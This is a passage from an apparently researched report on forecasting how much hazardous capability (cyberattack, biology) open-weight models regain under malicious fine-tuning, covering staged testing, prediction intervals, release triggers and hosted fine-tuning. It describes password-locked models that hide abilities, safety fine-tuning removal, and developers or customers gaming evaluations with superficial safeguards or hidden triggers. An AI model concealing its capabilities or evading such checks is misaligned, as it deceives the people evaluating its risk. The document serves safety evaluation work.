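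Probes can also overstate a model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens, and the probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, even though the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Evidently, a probe can detect a subject in a model that has little knowledge of it. Probes on the filtered models did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a useful probe should test details within the subject. The same applies to tests on other filtered models, such as the genome model Evo 2.

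An evaluator therefore has to know why a signal is low before using it to forecast recovery. Developers know what they did to their own models, but outsiders may have to infer it, and the start of a fine-tuning run can help them do so. The RMU model's loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually. A short run takes far less work than the full test and could keep an evaluator from mistaking suppressed knowledge for missing knowledge.

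### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model's score on a test of hazardous capability can be hard to interpret from outside the company that trained it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

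Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the sizes of K3 and K3.1 Pro that they share a base model and differ mainly in their later training, which included much more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro. If so, K3.1 Pro still has whatever that base learned about hacking, unlike the *Deep Ignorance* models, which were trained without the hazardous text from the start.

Refusals probably don't explain much of the gap either. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits when British and American government evaluators tested it. K3.1 Pro's safeguards could be stricter. But both of Moonshot's figures come from versions of the new model, and the company attributes the difference between them to the training material.

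The 81% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The 90.5% is a better guide to the ceiling, because this kind of model can reach that level when its training includes the missing material. An attacker with similar data and as much compute as Moonshot could probably reach 90.5% too, and might go further by concentrating on exploits, since Moonshot was training a general-purpose model.

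Neither figure does much to predict what an attacker with a smaller budget could recover. If the missing material mostly taught the model to apply skills it already had, a few demonstrations might restore the lost performance, as they did with the password-locked models. If it taught techniques the model had never seen, recovery could take far more data. Either explanation is consistent with a drop of 9.5 points.

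According to Constantin, Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Nobody appears to have reported a score for a maliciously fine-tuned version. An outside team could measure how much training recovery takes by training the released model on 10, 100 and 1,000 exploit challenges and recording when it passes 90.5% on tasks it hasn't seen. They would need a comparable set of tasks, because Moonshot's test is in-house. Moonshot could also give the uncut version the same training, to separate the improvement that came from restoring the missing material from what any model would gain with extra practice.

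## Using a forecast in a release decision

None of these signals is accurate enough to approve a release by itself, but a developer can use them to decide which models to attack and how thoroughly. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) proposes tiered testing of this kind for the EU, where regulators must keep burdens in proportion to their aims. Evaluators would start with inexpensive tests and move to more demanding ones when results are inconclusive, saturated or worrying.

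In their scheme, a clear failure on a simplified task can rule out elevated risk, while success is only a weak warning. For example, the hacking test HonestCyberEval gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw with this help is unlikely to find one in a large, unfamiliar program. This reasoning works for the model as tested, but not for fine-tuned versions. The Pythia and password-locked models failed tests that they did much better on after fine-tuning. A failure is reassuring about fine-tuned versions only if the evaluator has removed refusals, taught the model the test's format and found no sign that anyone suppressed the knowledge.

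### From screening to a full attack

A developer can screen every checkpoint using domain loss, multiple-choice probabilities, few-shot scores and, where a program can grade the answers, pass@k. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, provides for such checks. Companies that sign the Code run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points, such as a set amount of training compute or a change in who has access, but they must still complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also covers leading indicators and ways to choose which training runs need fuller evaluation.

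If the signals are high or disagree, the next step is a short fine-tuning run. For example, low loss on virology papers and a poor few-shot score may mean that the model has the facts but can't yet use them. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) provide a template in *TAMPERTEST*. They fine-tuned 11 small models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, including WMDP's biology section. Each run used at most 8.2 million tokens. By the usual estimate of training compute, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take less than half an hour on one H100.

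*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that even attacks lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models cost far more to tune. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 3 trillion parameters would take up all the memory of 75 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each, and training would need more.

Dahlgren and Muhamed found that scores did not change steadily during fine-tuning and sometimes recovered temporarily, so a single early reading can be misleading. Some of this movement may be noise, since a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. Dahlgren and Muhamed summarise each run by multiplying the error rate on hazardous questions by accuracy on general ones, then averaging over the run. That average is useful for comparing defences, but an attacker would keep the most dangerous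 checkpoint. For a release decision, the evaluator should report the highest score on hazardous questions among checkpoints where the model still works.

It is important to check that the model still works. A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called TAR got 91.7% of the hazardous questions wrong on average, while random guessing would get 75% wrong. Its general accuracy averaged 14.4%, so it was probably broken rather than safe.

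| Stage | When to use it | What a high score shows | What a low score shows | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | At every checkpoint | The model can already do the task, if the signal tests the task itself | Tuning can wait while the weights stay private | Minutes for a multiple-choice test |
| Short fine-tuning run | Signals are high or disagree | The ceiling is at least this high | Similar small attacks probably fail | Tens of dollars for a small model |
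| Full attack | The forecast range reaches the threshold, or a developer plans to publish a near-frontier model | The ceiling is at least this high | The recipes tried were not enough | Weeks of expert work, and up to seven figures in compute |

Two figures give a rough guide to the money and time the full attack needs. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget for its attacker, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Short runs on smaller models from the same family can improve the forecast, for instance through Snell and colleagues' emergence law.

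### Validating the forecast

To validate a forecast, an evaluator needs both the signal before any attack and the score after an attack with a fixed budget, for each of many models. The evaluator fits a formula to the data from some of the models and tests it on the rest.

The test should hold out whole model families. Models in a family share training data, a tokenizer and much of their training recipe, so a formula fitted to the 8- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models already contains a lot of information about the 70-billion one. It may be much less accurate for a model from a new developer. The same concern applies to learned combinations of signals, such as Zeng and colleagues' classifier, which they tested only on variants of one model.

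The forecast should include a prediction interval, a range that should contain the tuned score of a new model with a stated probability. If the formula is a straight line fitted to n models, the standard error of a forecast for a model with signal x₀ is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / the sum over i of (xᵢ − x̄)²),

where s is the typical scatter of tuned scores around the line and x̄ is the average signal. The last term grows as the new model moves away from the existing data, and a frontier model will often be at or beyond the edge. Suppose 12 models have an average signal of 30 with a standard deviation of 10, and the scatter is 4.7 points. For a new model with a signal of 55, the standard error is 6.0 points. The evaluator should then check the intervals on the held-out families. If far fewer than 90% of the tuned scores fall inside the 90% intervals, the forecast is overconfident.

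The most important figure for a release decision is the forecast's false-negative rate. Among models that cross the danger threshold after tuning, this is the share that the forecast had cleared. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 independent crossings with no misses. Nobody appears to have published anything close to that for a hazardous task. Evaluators can test the forecast on lower thresholds or harmless tasks, where crossings are common, but they then have to assume that its errors are similar near the real threshold.

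Staged testing can also leave screening errors undetected. If the developer runs fine-tuning attacks only on models with high signals, nobody finds out how dangerous the others could have become, so false negatives never appear in the record. The evaluator should therefore also attack a random sample of the models that screening would have cleared.

### A high correlation with one dangerous miss

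A signal that correlates strongly with fine-tuned scores can still miss a dangerous model. Suppose ten models have signals of 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 55. After fine-tuning, each of the first nine scores the same as its signal, but the tenth scores 75. The correlation between signal and tuned score is 0.96, and the signal ranks all ten models correctly. However, a formula fitted to the first nine would forecast 55 for the tenth. If the danger threshold is 60, that forecast would wrongly put the tenth model below it, and the tenth is the only model that crosses it.

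The correlation is high because it depends on all ten models, nine of which are far from dangerous after tuning. This could easily happen in practice, since the strongest model may be the first with all the component skills that a task requires, so that a few demonstrations teach it to combine them. It may also have had a kind of training that the older models lacked. Evaluators should therefore also fit the formula to weaker models, use it to forecast the strongest ones, and report the errors for the strongest models separately.

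### A forecast of 48 and a threshold of 60

Suppose the danger threshold is 60 and the formula predicts a tuned score of 48, with a standard error of 6. The threshold is two standard errors above the forecast. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model passes 60 is

1 − Φ((60 − 48) / 6) = 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 2%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Now suppose an attacker has a recipe that adds 5 points to what the attacks in the validation data would achieve. The expected score rises to 53, the threshold is only 1.17 standard errors away, and the chance of passing it rises to about 12%. An improvement smaller than one standard error has made a dangerous result about five times as likely.

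These figures are slightly too low if the formula is based on only 12 models. Student's t distribution, which allows for a small sample, gives 3.7% and 13.5%. The risk also accumulates across releases. If developers published 50 models, each with an independent 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one crossing it would be about 68%.

To set a trigger for the full test, a developer can work backwards from the chance of a miss they are willing to accept:

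trigger = T − zσ − δ.

The trigger for a full test is T − δ − zσ, where T is the danger threshold, δ is an allowance for better fine-tuning recipes, σ is the standard error, and z is the number of standard errors for the accepted chance of exceeding T. With T = 60, σ = 6 and δ = 5, the trigger is about 47 for a 10% chance, 45 for 5%, and 41 for 1%. A model with a forecast of 48 would get the full test in all three cases. Without the allowance for better recipes, the 5% trigger would be 50 and the model would skip the test.

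### When nobody can recall the weights

A developer that underestimates a model's hazardous capability can withdraw the model if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but can't withdraw published weights. The developer should therefore accept a lower chance of underestimating the capability when it plans to publish the weights. It should also use a larger allowance δ, which has to cover fine-tuning recipes that people invent for as long as the model is worth attacking.

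A simple calculation suggests how much lower the trigger should be. If p is the chance that the model crosses the threshold, q is the chance that the full test would reveal this, L is the harm that the developer would then prevent, and c is the cost of the test, the test is worth running when

p × q × L > c.

With invented values of $2 million for the test, a 50% chance of detection and $1 billion of preventable harm, the test is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.4%, and the 2% in the example is well above that. Nobody can estimate the preventable harm, L, precisely, so the calculation supports a low trigger but doesn't determine its exact value. The calculation applies only to the decision to test. Withholding a model has a much larger downside, because it deprives researchers, businesses and defenders of the benefits of open weights.

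The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin has to allow for capability improvements after the assessment, for evaluations that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. In the formula above, δ would cover the first two, and σ should reflect the third.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, also argue for lower capability thresholds for open weights in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, again without giving a number. They point out that publishing the weights gives every kind of attacker access at once, and that a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for people who couldn't have done it themselves. One of their reasons is that a released model's score understates what an attacker could extract from it.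 A forecast of the fine-tuned ceiling already includes that difference, so a developer using one should lower the threshold only for the remaining reasons, such as irreversibility and the wider range of attackers.

### What guidance and developers accept

Recent guidance consistently calls for actual fine-tuning before an open-weight release. In their 2026 framework, Concordia AI and Z.AI call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step". They also want developers to re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or mode of release. In the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that worst-case assessment of open weights requires studying malicious fine-tuning. They add that such study is uncommon and that nobody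 yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

*Open Technical Problems* also calls such tests necessary but warns that trying every possible attack would take too much compute. Researchers don't yet know which attacks they can safely leave out.

Few developers follow this advice. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. When *Open Technical Problems* came out, its contributors knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

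Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* later reported that the company had trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found them no more useful for weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models. The company describes this training as a way to remove refusals and doesn't mention teaching the models new hazardous skills, so the test seems closer to the short run in the staged procedure than to OpenAI's full attack.

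No developer appears to have published a safety framework that explicitly accepts a signal from the unmodified model in place of fine-tuning for an open-weight release. The closest is Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes a "leading indicators assessment" for ruling out some scenarios before the company examines a model's capabilities in more depth. The assessment is for choosing which scenarios to study rather than forecasting a fine-tuned score. METR has also drafted a template policy for developers not yet at the frontier, in which a general capability threshold and evaluations that need few resources come before tests for specific hazards.

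Most official and company policies instead call for evaluations that try to bring out a model's full capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists, as a shared element, an intention to evaluate models without underestimating their full capabilities. The Code requires evaluators to at least match relevant attackers' ability to draw out a model's capabilities, and it lists fine-tuning as one method. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with that standard.

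There are two partial exceptions. Concordia AI and Z.AI accept simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, so a measure of general ability can already determine how much testing a model gets. This could miss a model that is weak in general but strong in virology. The Code lets a developer reduce its assessment, and skip independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and hazardous ability, and the developer must have no other reason to expect materially greater risk.

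The benchmark condition would be unreliable if the scores came only from the models as released. Fine-tuning erased most of Qwen 1.5's lead on MMLU, and it could also create a gap between two models that started with equal scores. Short fine-tuning runs on both models would make the comparison much more convincing.

### Affordable checks and the incentive to game them

Signals that take little compute to measure would let many more people check a developer's conclusions. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, METR reviewed the method but did not try to assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it. An outside group with suitable access could measure loss, few-shot scores and pass@k, then compare the results with those of other models. It could also screen all 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed, which would be impractical with full attacks.

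People may skip a test that would have revealed a problem because the forecast looks precise. *Open Technical Problems* warns that without common tests of fine-tuned models, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Unlearning and circuit breaking could already be used this way, since both can make a model's signals look safe without withstanding fine-tuning. Even a developer who uses either in good faith might produce a misleading signal.

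Choosing between checkpoints can have the same effect without any special training. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same fine-tuned ceiling, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the developer releases the checkpoint with the lowest forecast, that forecast will be about 9 points too low on average. Errors for checkpoints from the same run are probably correlated, which would reduce the effect, but the developer should still report every checkpoint it screened.

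An outside evaluator can make the forecast harder to game by choosing some of the test questions after the developer has fixed the weights. Developers should disclose any unlearning or data filtering, and any model that has had either should get at least a short fine-tuning run, however low its signals are. Running full fine-tuning attacks on randomly chosen models would give developers a reason to reduce the hazardous capability that fine-tuning can reach, instead of only the signals used to predict it.

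### Hosted fine-tuning

A company can also let customers fine-tune a model on its own servers without giving them the weights. Thinking Machines does this with Tinker, a service where customers supply their own data, loss functions and training loops. Thinking Machines acknowledges that such services allow more serious misuse than ordinary access to a model, but argues that the risk is lower than with open weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access.

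The provider can also limit B, the attacker's budget, by capping the number of examples or training steps. It then needs to forecast the ceiling within that cap. A cap should help most when an attacker has to teach the model a lot of new material. It helps much less when the model already has the ability, because removing refusals or a password lock can take very few examples. An attacker might also disguise harmful training data, and *Open Technical Problems* lists reliable detection of such data as an unsolved problem.

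If the provider keeps the tuned weights on its servers, it can test each customer's tuned model before making it available and block any that cross the threshold. This is better than forecasting because it measures the result of the fine-tuning directly, although a customer could still try to hide the dangerous ability behind a password.

Hosted access can also be a step towards publication. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Models fine-tuned on a hosted service could provide paired data for improving forecasts. Thinking Machines does not specify what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. A good safety record under a cap is weak evidence that the weights are safe to release, because publication removes the cap.
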